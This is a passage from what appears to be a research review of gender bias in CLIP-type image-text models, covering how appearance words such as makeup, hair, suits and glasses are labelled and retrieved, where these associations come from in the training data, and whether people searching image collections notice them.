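To check whether such labels were accurate, Schwemmer and colleagues hired crowd workers to assess 9,250 of the Twitter images. Each worker saw 30 images with five possible labels each, some from Google's service and others drawn at random from the labels of other images. The researchers concluded that correct labels can still be biased, because a service returns only a few of the many labels that would be true. It can, for example, label the hair in a woman's photo and the suit in a man's.

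Their test for this kind of bias accounts for what the images show. If women and men in a set of photographs wear suits equally often, an unbiased service should return the label "suit" equally often for both. More generally, a woman in a suit should be as likely to get the label as a man in a suit, which is the same requirement as equal recall in a search. In a photo library that stores these labels as keywords, a search for "suit" will miss any photograph of a woman in a suit that lacks the keyword.

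### The same test on CLIP

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), most of them at OpenAI, ran a similar test on CLIP ViT-L/14 in *Evaluating CLIP*, again with photographs of members of Congress. CLIP has no fixed vocabulary of labels, so they supplied one list of 300 occupations and another that combined all the labels the three commercial services had returned for the photographs.

When used as a classifier, CLIP usually compares an image with every label on a list and converts the similarity scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Agarwal and colleagues kept every label with a probability above a cut-off, first 4% and then 0.5%. For one image, at most 25 labels can reach 4% and at most 200 can reach 0.5%. The cut-offs apply to these probabilities rather than to the similarity scores.

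On the occupation list, the most probable labels at a 4% threshold, including "lawmaker" and "legislator", were much the same for women and men. At 0.5%, the labels were less accurate and more stereotyped, with "nanny" and "housekeeper" beginning to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

The combined list produced the results about appearance. CLIP attached labels about hair and looks more often to women, and the differences for "brown hair" and "blonde" were statistically significant. Men more often got "executive" and "doctor". Only four occupations went more often to women, and three of them were names for someone who presents television news. (The fourth was "judge".)

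"Suit" and "tie" joined the labels most skewed towards men only at the 0.5% cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues plausibly attribute this to labels such as "executive" and "military person", which CLIP gave only to men at 4% but also to women at 0.5%. Those labels no longer set men apart, so clothing words took their place. The words that described women stayed uncommon among men even at the lower cut-off, so they were not displaced. The link between women and hair labels therefore looks more robust than the link between men and suits.

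Part of the hair result may be accurate. Men in Congress are probably more likely than their female colleagues to be grey or bald, so fewer of them have brown or blond hair to label. Agarwal and colleagues did not count how many men and women had each hair colour, so their results do not meet the test that Schwemmer and colleagues proposed. The same doubt applies to "tie", since far more men than women wear one.

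Labelling and searching can give different results because CLIP labels a photograph by comparing the scores of all the labels for it, whereas a search compares the scores of all the photographs for one query. Suppose "suit" has the same similarity score, $s$, with a man's portrait and a woman's, but "long hair" and "hairstyle" also fit the woman's portrait very well. The probability of "suit" is its weight, $\exp(s/\tau)$, divided by the total weight of all the labels. If that weight is 1 and the total is 150 for the man and 250 for the woman, "suit" gets 0.67% for him and 0.4% for her. It passes the 0.5% cut-off only for the man, although a search for "suit" would rank the two portraits equally.

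Another experiment in *Evaluating CLIP* shows how strong this competition can be. When the list of labels included words for criminals and animals, CLIP put 29.5% of FairFace images of people aged 10 to 19 into one of those categories. Agarwal and colleagues then added one label, "child", and the figure fell to 14.7%, even though the images and their similarity scores with the old labels had not changed.

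The Congress results are good evidence that CLIP describes women and men differently, but weaker evidence about image searches. They make it likely that a search for "brown hair" would favour women, but confirming this would require a search on photographs with known hair colours.

### Appearance words in the So-B-IT audit

In their 2024 audit, Hamidieh and colleagues searched photographs of faces using So-B-IT, their list of words in categories such as occupation, behaviour, religion and appearance. They put each adjective into a phrase of the form "a photo of a stylish person", retrieved the 100 FairFace photographs with the highest similarity scores and counted the women and men.

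The four models were OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32; an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 trained on the LAION-2B dataset; FaceCLIP, a version trained only on images of faces; and DebiasCLIP, a version altered to reduce gender bias. OpenCLIP had the most gender bias of the four but the least racial bias.

In OpenCLIP, the appearance word most strongly associated with men was "handsome", with an association score of 1.19, and the one most strongly associated with women was "pretty", at 0.68. If the scores follow a normal distribution within each gender, a randomly chosen man's photograph would score higher than a randomly chosen woman's for "handsome" about 85% of the time, and a woman's would score higher than a man's for "pretty" about 70% of the time. Both association scores exceed the highest that Hamidieh and colleagues list between an appearance word and a racial group, which is 0.58 for "cute" and East Asian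 faces.

But both words have gendered meanings, so their scores mainly show that OpenCLIP has learned how people use them. The behaviour category provides better evidence of stereotyping, because its words "ambitious" (0.53 for men) and "bossy" (0.60 for women) can describe anyone and neither trait is visible in a photograph of a face.

The 25 appearance words include "attractive", "chubby", "elegant", "muscular", "old" and "tall". None refers to makeup, hair, beards or glasses. The closest are perhaps "groomed" and "glamorous", which might return images of people wearing makeup, though a person can be groomed or glamorous without it.

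Across the four models, occupation was by far the category most skewed by gender. A few of the roughly 165 occupation words are gendered, such as "waitress", "policeman" and "delivery man", but too few to account for the whole difference. *SANER* (2024) used a different measure and also found occupations more skewed than adjectives. For the original CLIP, the average gender MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace was 0.337 for occupations and 0.229 for adjectives. Measured against an even split, those values correspond to about 70% and 63% of the top results being from one gender. On a second image set, PATA, the values were lower, at 0.187 for occupations and 0.121 for adjectives.

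The audit's average over 25 words does not show that appearance concepts are less of a problem, because it mixes "handsome" and "pretty" with words like "old" and "short", for which there is less reason to expect a strong skew. It also leaves out the attributes that people search for to find a particular look, so the audit compares "engineer" with "stylish" but not with "lipstick".

### Beards, glasses and blond hair in CLIP's embeddings

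In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for specific attributes in CLIP's embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an embedding into many features, then rebuilds the embedding from them. Most of the features are zero for any one image. Their autoencoder expanded the 768 numbers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding into 6,144 features.

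To name a feature, the researchers compared its direction in the shared space with the text embeddings of a list of words. They accepted the closest word only if the match was strong and much better than the match with the second-closest word. More than 120 features received names this way, such as "smile".

They then trained a simple classifier to predict CelebA's gender label from CLIP's image embeddings, which it did almost perfectly. To test each feature's effect, they increased it in a photograph's embedding and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. Increasing "bearded" moved the prediction towards male, "glasses" did the same but less strongly, and "blondes" moved it towards female. They illustrated the effect with one photograph of a woman and one of a man. They also compared the strength of six features with the classifier's predictions across CelebA images. The same three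 stood out, while "black", "hair" and "ginger" did not.

The result for beards is unsurprising, but the results for blond hair and glasses are more interesting because both are common among women and men. However, the classifier learned from CelebA, so it could have picked up the link between glasses and men from that dataset even if CLIP had none. The same may be true of blond hair.

The experiment also measures how an attribute affects a guess about gender, not how gender affects the ranking in a search for "blonde". The two are related. If CLIP's direction for "blonde" also points partly towards "woman", women with brown hair would rank slightly higher in the search and blond men would rank lower. However, Zaigrajew and colleagues did not run that search, and a classifier can rely on a direction that has little effect on average similarity scores.

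CLIP's embeddings contain the information needed for such an effect. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used CLIP to sort 162,770 CelebA images by gender. CLIP classified practically all the women and 96% of the men correctly, and misclassified roughly 2,700 men as women. The published results give only the totals, not how many of these men had long hair or wore makeup.

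### Direct tests of makeup and hairstyle queries

Very few studies directly test whether appearance concepts are tied to one gender. No published study appears to have searched for makeup, lipstick or a hairstyle and reported recall separately for women and men, either with CLIP or with the embedding models released in 2025 and 2026. The best-known makeup search, which Yuan and colleagues ran on CelebA, was an illustration rather than a direct test. There also seem to be no results by gender for natural or Afro-textured hair, even though hairstyle queries are an obvious place for gender and race to interact.

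Related studies tend not to measure whether individual appearance concepts are tied to one gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses a suit query only as an example. Its experiment tested two CLIP models and XVLM on gender-neutral versions of Flickr30K captions, and it reports the average skew over all the captions. Konavoor and colleagues tested no appearance concepts.

CelebA has labels for heavy makeup, lipstick, beards, glasses and several kinds of hair. *FairCLIP* (2022) used those labels to train a method for reducing bias. However, *FairCLIP* tested retrieval on other datasets, because searches based on the labelled attributes of face datasets gave poor results for every method, including the unaltered model.

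One likely reason is that many of the labels are yes-or-no but describe traits that vary by degree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on CelebA's labels and examined how many images fell close to the boundary between yes and no. Few images did for eyeglasses, blond hair, moustaches and goatees, but many did for heavy makeup, lipstick, brown hair, wavy hair and "no beard", the last presumably because of stubble.

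CelebA's "heavy makeup" label can distort error measurements in a makeup search. A woman with moderate makeup may lack the label, so if a search for "makeup" returns her, the result counts as a mistake even though she is visibly wearing makeup. Some of the apparent confusion between makeup and femininity would then come from the labels. A researcher could reduce the problem by searching for "heavy makeup" and rechecking borderline faces, but CelebA has so few men with that label that recall for men would remain very uncertain.

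Glasses would make a better first test on CelebA. Whether someone wears them is usually clear, and about a fifth of the wearers are women, so recall could be measured meaningfully for both women and men. A gap in recall between them would be hard to attribute to the meaning of the word or to the labels.

There is even less evidence on newer models. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) includes a small retrieval experiment on the visual embeddings of recent models that generate text. The researchers matched pictures of workers whose gender was unclear to the closest reference pictures of people whose gender was obvious. Women made up about 70–80% of the matches for florists and preschool teachers, but almost none of the matches for construction workers. Yet when the models had to choose a gender in words for florists and preschool teachers,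 they tended to answer "male". An embedding can therefore carry an association that does not appear in the model's written answers.

The experiment has a serious weakness, which its report acknowledges. The reference pictures of women showed indoor service work, while those of men showed physical work outdoors, so a picture of a florist's shop may have matched the women's pictures because both were indoors. The experiment also compared images with other images rather than with typed queries, and covered only occupations.

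### Makeup, beards and hairstyles in chat models

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius et al., 2026) tested makeup, beards and hairstyles on recent chat models, which answer questions about a picture. It examined how adding makeup or changing a hairstyle alters a model's assessment of the person pictured. In image search, the concern is instead that the word "makeup" favours pictures of women.

The study used 500 realistic generated faces, 274 of men and 226 of women, with plain backgrounds, neutral expressions and no makeup or glasses. An image editor then changed one thing at a time while keeping the face recognisable, so each edited picture can be compared with its original.

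Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged 15,726 of the images. For each image, a model chose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure" or "wealthy" and "poor", for 25 pairs in all. Kolli and colleagues repeated every question 12 times with different wording orders and random seeds. They measured how much an edit changed how often the models picked the favourable description. The table gives that change in percentage points, averaged over the models and pairs.

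| Edit | Men's faces | Women's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Full beard | +7.5 | not tested |
| Red lipstick | not tested | +6.8 |
| Heavy makeup | not tested | +3.6 |
| Light makeup | not tested | +0.8 |
| Long hair | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Short hair | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Messy hair | −5.3 | −6.9 |
| Blond hair | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +4.8 | +4.3 |
| Business clothes | +11.7 | +11.1 |

Glasses, blond hair and business clothes changed the models' judgments by almost the same amount for both genders. Long hair, however, made the judgments slightly less favourable towards men and slightly more favourable towards women, a gap of 2.7 points. The gap is small compared with the effect of messy hair, but it is what one would expect if the models treat long hair as more normal for women than for men. Multiple piercings showed a similar split, at −2.3 points for men and +1.1 for women, which an average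 over both genders would mostly hide.

The large effect of business clothes may not come from the clothes alone, because those edits also changed the picture from head and shoulders to the whole body. The averages also combine very different questions. Across all the edits, ratings of "stylish" against "unstylish" shifted most, by about 24 points, while ratings of honesty and loyalty barely changed. A beard or red lipstick probably makes these models rate someone as more stylish or wealthier, and has less effect on their ratings of trustworthiness.

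The size of the effects depends heavily on the model. The average shift over all the edits was +2.7 points for Pixtral and +0.4 for Qwen3-VL. The effects were smaller for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3, although they appeared on the same kinds of question.

Kolli and colleagues put makeup only on women's faces and beards only on men's, so their benchmark can't show how the models judge men wearing makeup, which is the comparison that matters most here. They also dropped braids and buns for men, because their image generator rarely produced them and drew them noticeably worse than women's. They generated Afro hairstyles for the dataset but left them out of the tests. The difficulty with men's braids suggests that synthetic faces may not easily make up for the shortage of photographs of unusual combinations, since the generator can have trouble with those combinations too.

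## Where the associations come from

A CLIP-type model learns about makeup, beards and suits from web photographs and the text that accompanied them. The 400 million image-text pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP are private, so outsiders can't count how often the word "makeup" appears beside a picture of a woman. LAION-400M, an open dataset of about the same size, allows such counts. Several OpenCLIP models were trained on it, so researchers can compare the counts with what those models associate with women and men.

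### Who appears in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used an object detector to draw a box around each person in the images from about 376 million downloaded pairs. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. Three chat models then sorted a sample of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers trained and tested a classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used it to label the rest.

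About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images show both.

To check the labels, two people independently judged 648 of the images. The classifier never labelled a person they saw as a woman as a man, or the reverse. Most disagreements were over people the annotators called "unclear" but the classifier labelled anyway, sometimes from clothing alone when most of the person was hidden. The labels are good enough for counting millions of images, but the check is less reassuring for appearance concepts, because it would miss the error if the annotators and the classifier both mistook a man in full makeup for a woman.

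Few images in LAION-400M show women and men together. This matters because a caption describes a whole image and does not tie its words to particular parts of it. If a photograph captioned "easy makeup for beginners" shows only a woman, training can link the word "makeup" to her face, hair, earrings or lipstick. If a man without makeup stood next to her, the word would accompany his features too, and gender would be a poorer clue to the caption.

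Gender is also often easier to see than makeup. The images in LAION-400M are 256 pixels square, and most of the boxes cover less than a tenth of the image. A standing figure that fills a tenth might be 130 pixels tall, with a head less than 20 pixels high. Hair length and clothing are visible at that size, but lipstick usually isn't.

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. In theory, contrastive training pushes the similarity score $s$ between an image $v$ and a text $t$ towards

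$$\frac{s(v,t)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{P(v,t)}{P(v)\,P(t)} + \text{constant}$$

where the fraction compares how often the image and the text occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose half of the images show women and half show men, but 90% of the captions about makeup accompany women. If gender is the only clue in the picture, a makeup caption is nine times as likely for an image of a woman as for an image of a man. The gap in $s/\tau$ is then ln 9, or 2.2. The temperature $\tau$ in the released CLIP models is about 0.01, so the gap in similarity score is about 0.02, the same size as the gap between male and female medical professionals for "doctor". When makeup is plainly visible, an ideal model would have little use for gender. Real models fall somewhere in between.

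### From captions to association scores

The same researchers tested how well these counts predict a model's associations. They took words from So-B-IT and from a list of 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that Guilbeault and colleagues used in a 2024 study of online images. They kept the words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 356 words from So-B-IT and 2,261 social categories.

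For each word $c$, they found every caption containing it and kept the images that show only women or only men. The women's share of those images, $f(c)$, is the measure of bias in the dataset. They then calculated the word's association score, $d(c)$, in a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Finally, they fitted a straight line through all the words:

$$d(c) \approx a + b\,f(c)$$

R-squared, the fraction of the variation in $d$ between words that the line accounts for, was 0.71 for the longer list when the association scores were calculated with pictures from LAION-400M itself. It was 0.64 with the PHASE photographs and 0.57 with the synthetic faces that Hausladen and colleagues used. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

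This is the best evidence so far that the associations come from the training data, and the relationship is strong given that the method only counts words. The researchers say it predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but the fit describes differences between words, not the overall amount of bias. If a model doubled every association it found in the data, $b$ would double and R-squared would not change. If it shifted every word equally towards men, only $a$ would change. A high R-squared therefore can't show whether a model copies the imbalance in its data or exaggerates it.

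The line leaves 29–43% of the variation unexplained, and a curve explains only one to three percentage points more. The researchers suggest that some of the rest arises indirectly, when a word picks up an association from other words that often appear with it. "Eyeliner" might inherit one from "makeup" even if few of its own captions accompany a face. The training procedure could also matter, and some of the unexplained variation is presumably noise, since a word with 100 captions gives a rough estimate of $f$. Nobody changed the captions and retrained the model, so the test shows a strong correlation but not how much the bias would fall if the data were balanced.

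The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT words, which include the appearance words. The researchers think this is probably because many of these words are general adjectives that often describe things other than people, such as an elegant sofa or an old bridge. The model also learns from captions for such things, but $f$ counts only images of people.

Makeup words probably have a similar problem. Many web pictures captioned "lipstick" presumably show a tube rather than a face. That could weaken the model's link between lipstick and women, or make the link depend on pink packaging and other words in the caption. Counting the women and men who appear with the word "lipstick" would be a useful first check, but it would probably predict the model's gender association less well than the same count for "sailor".

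### The choice of data and the size of the model

If the associations come from the data, a larger model or dataset will not necessarily reduce them. Four studies are relevant to this question, and their results conflict partly because each measured something different.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, covered the most models, 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how strongly each model associated groups, such as women and men, with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. They then used a regression to separate the effects of dataset, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs, and found that only the choice of dataset had a significant effect.

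Models trained on datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to have higher scores. Those trained on DFN, whose image-text pairs were selected by a neural network, scored highest, 0.61 above models trained on CC12M, a dataset that replaces people's names with the word "person". The regression pooled tests about people with tests about flowers and insects or instruments and weapons, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that filtering makes a model more sexist. A model that associates flowers more strongly with pleasant things has simply learned more. In the gender tests, the models usually associated women with pleasant things more than men, and in two of the four versions of the test this difference shrank as the models' accuracy rose.

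Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared fewer models but matched them more closely. They tested OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, each in two sizes, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The OpenCLIP models were trained on either 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION. Each model assigned labels to photographs from lists of words about crime, warmth and competence. The measure, which they also call Max Skew, is the relative gap between how often women and men get a label. If 12% of one gender and 8% of the other get it, the skew is 0.5. The table averages their three gender results for each model.

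| Model | Training pairs | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million, OpenAI | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, OpenAI | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million, LAION | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, LAION | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion, LAION | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion, LAION | 1.21 | 0.57 |

The difference is clearest for the larger model trained on 400 million pairs, where the gap with LAION data is about six to eight times the gap with OpenAI's data. The abstract says that LAION data improves gender fairness, but the paper's results mostly show the opposite. Model size also seems to matter, but not in a consistent direction. A larger model had a smaller gap with OpenAI's data and usually a larger one with LAION's.

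The evidence that more LAION data makes the bias worse is weaker than Al Sahili and colleagues suggest. The bias did worsen on FairFace, but on PATA the gap barely changed for the small model and halved for the large one. Most of the differences in the table come from the crime labels, which the models gave to only 3–13% of the photographs. A model that assigns these labels rarely but unevenly can score worse than one that assigns them often. Crime labels are also very different from appearance concepts such as glasses and hairstyles.

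Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) came closer to appearance concepts in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They used 1,004 synthetic faces, each rated by at least 30 people for 34 attributes, including hair length and colour. For each attribute, they scored every face by its similarity to one phrase minus its similarity to the opposite phrase, such as "a photo of someone who has light hair" and the same phrase with "dark". They then compared the model's ranking of the faces with the human ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

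They tested 43 CLIP models in all. The table gives average correlations for groups of models trained on three sizes of LAION dataset.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Hair colour | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Long hair | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Well groomed | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
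| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The strongest predictor of a high correlation was how well the human raters agreed with one another. Dataset size had a smaller but significant effect, and Wolfe and colleagues detected no effect from the number of parameters. They describe all of this as models learning human biases, which fits "trustworthy", since nobody can see that in a face, but fits long hair much less well. A model whose output matches people's judgements of who has long hair is mostly recognising hair, so more data improved the models on that query.

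The first and third rows of the table are the most relevant to search. Even the models trained on the least data ranked faces by gender almost as people do, but their rankings for long hair were much less accurate. Part of the difference may come from the phrases or from disagreement among the raters. But it would also be expected if these models learn gender more easily than hair length, in which case gender would be a useful clue to hair length. Wolfe and colleagues did not test whether the models use it that way.

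The last of the four studies followed bias from the embeddings into search results. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP on face photographs of women and men from three racial groups. In the part most like an ordinary search, they measured how strongly each of many words was associated with a group, then retrieved the 500 images closest to the word and calculated the group's share. The rank correlation between the strength of association and the group's share was 0.78 on average, and 0.83 over all their experiments, including those that used an image to search for text.

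A strong correlation is expected, since the association scores and the rankings come from the same similarity scores. The correlation also holds when only the top results count, so a change in a word's association score will usually show up in search results.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues also conclude that larger and better models propagate more bias. The evidence for this is thin, resting mainly on the two CLIP models, with correlations such as 0.80 for the smaller and 0.88 for the larger. A higher correlation means that search results follow the embeddings more closely, which doesn't show that the embeddings are more biased. A model with tiny but consistent associations could have a higher correlation than one with large, erratic ones. They also cite the study of 131 models by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues as showing that bias grows with scale, but neither model size nor dataset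 size had a significant effect in that study.

The studies that varied the source of the training data agree that it affects the associations, and no study shows that larger models are reliably fairer. The findings on dataset size conflict. More data made models agree more with human raters, had no clear effect on pleasant and unpleasant associations, and had mixed effects on the crime and character labels. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues also contradict an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, in which those trained on larger datasets tended to show less gender bias. Their evidence is stronger because it covers 131 models, though their measure is less closely related to image search.

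Someone choosing a search model needs to know more than that its architecture is CLIP ViT-L/14. Two models with that architecture can differ several-fold in gender bias depending on their training data, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Gender in a few attention heads

Training leaves its associations somewhere in the network, and one study has begun to look for them. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Its image encoder has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that gather information from different parts of the picture. The final image embedding is a sum of contributions from the 384 heads and a few other components. Before the division by length that turns it into a cosine, the similarity between a text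 $t$ and an image $v$ is therefore also a sum:

$$t \cdot v = \sum_{l,h} t \cdot c_{l,h} + \text{other components}$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. If one head mainly detects whether a face looks feminine, it can add to the score for "nurse" without detecting anything about nursing.

To find such heads, Yasser and colleagues took photographs of people in 42 occupations and averaged each head's contribution within each occupation. They compared these averages with text embeddings for the occupation and for words such as "woman" and "masculine face". This identified four heads in the last three layers. They then replaced each head's contribution with its average over all the photographs, so that it no longer varied between photographs.

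The unaltered model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. For male doctors, the figures were 39.4% and 37.2%. Neutralising a single head in the final layer raised the share of female doctors labelled correctly to 26.3%, and neutralising all four heads raised it to 29.6%. The change also made the model more likely to label nurses as doctors, and accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points.

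Across all occupations, the effect was small. Yasser and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted occupation depended on gender among people with the same real occupation, using a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. Neutralising the selected heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, about 5%, while overall accuracy rose slightly. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381, but this comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers tuned the selection of heads to lower this statistic and did not tune the random sets. The procedure had almost no effect for age, which suggests that information about age is more spread out or that the method is worse at finding it.

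Most of the gender bias therefore remained after the four heads were removed. It could come from other parts of the image encoder, or from the text encoder if the embedding of "nurse" lies close to that of "woman". Yasser and colleagues present their method as a way to diagnose bias rather than repair it. Using it for repair could also make searches for appearance concepts such as makeup less accurate, because a head that separates women from men probably responds to long hair and makeup, and neutralising it would weaken that response. The researchers tested only occupations, and they used image labelling rather than image search.

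### The model's share and the collection's share

The same model can give quite different results on two collections. In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) separated the model's influence from the collection's by running the same models on samples with different proportions of men. They drew each sample of 3,000 images from MSCOCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, so that men made up 30%, 50% or 70%. The queries were 500 captions, half from pictures of women and half from pictures of men.

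For each query, they calculated the share of the top five results that matched the gender of the person in the caption's own picture. The table gives the gap in this share between captions for pictures of women and captions for pictures of men, in percentage points, for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the gap for a search that ignored gender.

| Men in the collection | Gap with CLIP | Gap if the search ignored gender |
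|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7, in favour of women | 0 |
| 30% | 23.6, in favour of women | 40, in favour of women |
| 70% | 15.1, in favour of men | 40, in favour of men |

The balanced collection favours neither gender, so Lazzaro and colleagues attribute its gap of 3.7 points to the model. The unbalanced collections had a much larger effect, with gaps of 23.6 and 15.1 points. The effects of the collection and the model are roughly additive. If an unbalanced collection moves the gap by the same amount in either direction and the model always adds a little in favour of women, these gaps imply about 19 points from the collection and 4 from the model, close to the 3.7 measured directly. A CLIP model with a different image encoder, ResNet-101, gave similar figures.

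Searches for a specific picture can work better for the gender in the minority. Lazzaro and colleagues also checked how often the top five results included the exact picture a caption described. In the collection that was 70% men, CLIP found the right picture 11.3 percentage points more often for captions about women than for captions about men, even though the results for women contained more pictures of the wrong gender. The collection had fewer women, so fewer similar pictures could displace the right one.

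This test does not show that the collection matters five times as much as the model in a search for "makeup". Most of the test's captions name the person's gender, as in "a woman riding a horse", and the model used that information, which kept its gaps well below 40 points. The 3.7 points measure how evenly CLIP follows an instruction about gender. A search for "makeup" gives no such instruction, which leaves the results more open to both the model's own associations and the composition of the collection, so both effects could be larger than they were here.

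## Whether people who search image collections notice the bias

Anyone who searches for "makeup" and gets a page of women can see the skew. It is much harder to tell whether the search wrongly left out men in makeup or returned women who wear none. Few studies separate noticing a skew from noticing that it is a mistake.

What people notice also depends on why they are searching. Some know they are looking for bias, some are analysts testing something else, and most just want a picture. Research on all three groups mainly uses queries about occupations and character traits, so it offers little direct evidence about makeup and hairstyles.

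### People told to look for bias

People who look for bias find plenty of it. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images. The interviewers explained the subject, then had them search for a librarian, a wedding and a beautiful woman, among other things. Participants usually noticed the biases the researchers expected, and often mentioned others. Over the next two weeks, 22 of them sent in 160 reports of possible bias in the online systems they used. They found 86 by searching deliberately and 74 during everyday use.

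The 74 everyday cases average about one per person every four days. Most people would probably notice far fewer, since these participants had volunteered for a study of bias and earned $5 for each of up to six reports. At least one report was about an appearance concept. It described a search for "pretty ear piercings" that returned only white women.

The interface affects which biases people find. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 non-experts to check an image-captioning model for gender bias. Some had a basic interface, some could also mask parts of a picture, and some could filter the captions. An ordinary page of search results offers neither masking nor filtering. Masking helped people test whether a particular visual cue or part of the scene affected the caption, while filtering revealed broader differences in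 how the model described women and men.

Even experts using the same tool notice different things. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViBEx, a tool for examining pictures made by image generators. For gender, it starts with 50 pictures of women and 50 of men made by Stable Diffusion 3. When the user types a concept such as "long hair", a large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B calculates how similar the concept is to the pictures, and ViBEx displays the scores for both sets.

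Four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism looked for bias in image search. The three who compared women with men listed 20 concepts as possible biases, though they recorded two, "serious" and "child", as balanced. "Long hair" and "naked shoulders" leaned towards women, and "business look" towards men. Fifteen of the concepts appeared on only one expert's list, and none appeared on all three.

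Eschner and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures for each concept and used the FairFace classifier to count the women and men. The new pictures for "long hair" again leaned towards women, but this is weak confirmation because the classifier relies partly on hair length. Most of the other concepts that had leaned towards women in the original scores now leaned towards men. This does not necessarily mean the experts misread the first set. A generator that produces more pictures of men overall could show mostly men for "naked shoulders" even if bare shoulders are more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men.

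ViBEx can also lead people to notice a bias that isn't in the pictures. One expert found that "doctor" leaned towards men and "nurse" towards women, although the original pictures showed no doctors or nurses. The difference came from CLIP's own associations. (Stable Diffusion 3 turned out to have the same bias when asked to draw doctors and nurses.)

To check whether CLIP's scores were reliable enough for this purpose, Eschner and colleagues compared its scores for "beard" on 50 FairFace photographs of women and 50 of men. The photographs of men scored much higher. At the cutoff that best separated the two groups, the share of women scoring below it was 65 percentage points higher than the share of men. But the check did not separate men with beards from men without them, so a model that gave every man a high score for "beard" would also have passed.

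A second check found no significant difference in scores for "person" between photographs of Latino and white people, but with 50 photographs in each group, even a gap of 25 points would not have been significant.

In an earlier pilot, nine students and university staff compared pictures without CLIP's help. Those who compared women and men mostly listed obvious differences, such as long hair on women and beards on men. Three others compared pictures of Latino and Caucasian people, and all three reported a gender bias, even though the comparison was about race. People looking for bias evidently pay attention to gender.

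### "Formal wear" that was only men in suits

The most relevant result for appearance concepts comes from *VLSlice*, a 2023 paper by Slyman, Kahng and Lee. They asked 22 people with training or experience in machine learning to find groups of pictures that CLIP consistently rated as more or less like a CEO. The participants knew they were studying the model's behaviour, but nobody told them to look for gender or any other social category.

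The experiment used 3,000 pictures that CLIP matched to "a photo of a person", and gave each picture $I$ the score

$$\Delta C(I) = P_{\text{CEO}}(I) - P_{\text{person}}(I)$$

where $P_{\text{CEO}}$ is the picture's percentile for "a photo of a CEO" and $P_{\text{person}}$ is its percentile for "a photo of a person". A picture at the 90th percentile for "CEO" and the 40th for "person" scores 0.5. Like the subtraction that Hausladen and colleagues used, this stops a picture from ranking high just because it matches any phrase about a person.

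Some participants saw a plain list of pictures sorted by this score, like a page of search results. The others used VLSlice, a tool that groups similar pictures into clusters. Once a user has collected some pictures, VLSlice can show similar-looking pictures with scores of the opposite sign.

Many people who used the plain list made a set they called "formal wear" that contained only masculine-looking people in suits. They had found several such pictures next to one another, collected them and moved on. One VLSlice user began with a similar set, but after using the tool to look for contrasting pictures, he realised he had collected "men in suits" and looked for women's formal clothes. People who collected pictures of glasses wearers in VLSlice often found one cluster of masculine-looking wearers whom CLIP rated as more like CEOs and another of feminine-looking wearers whom it rated as less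 like CEOs.

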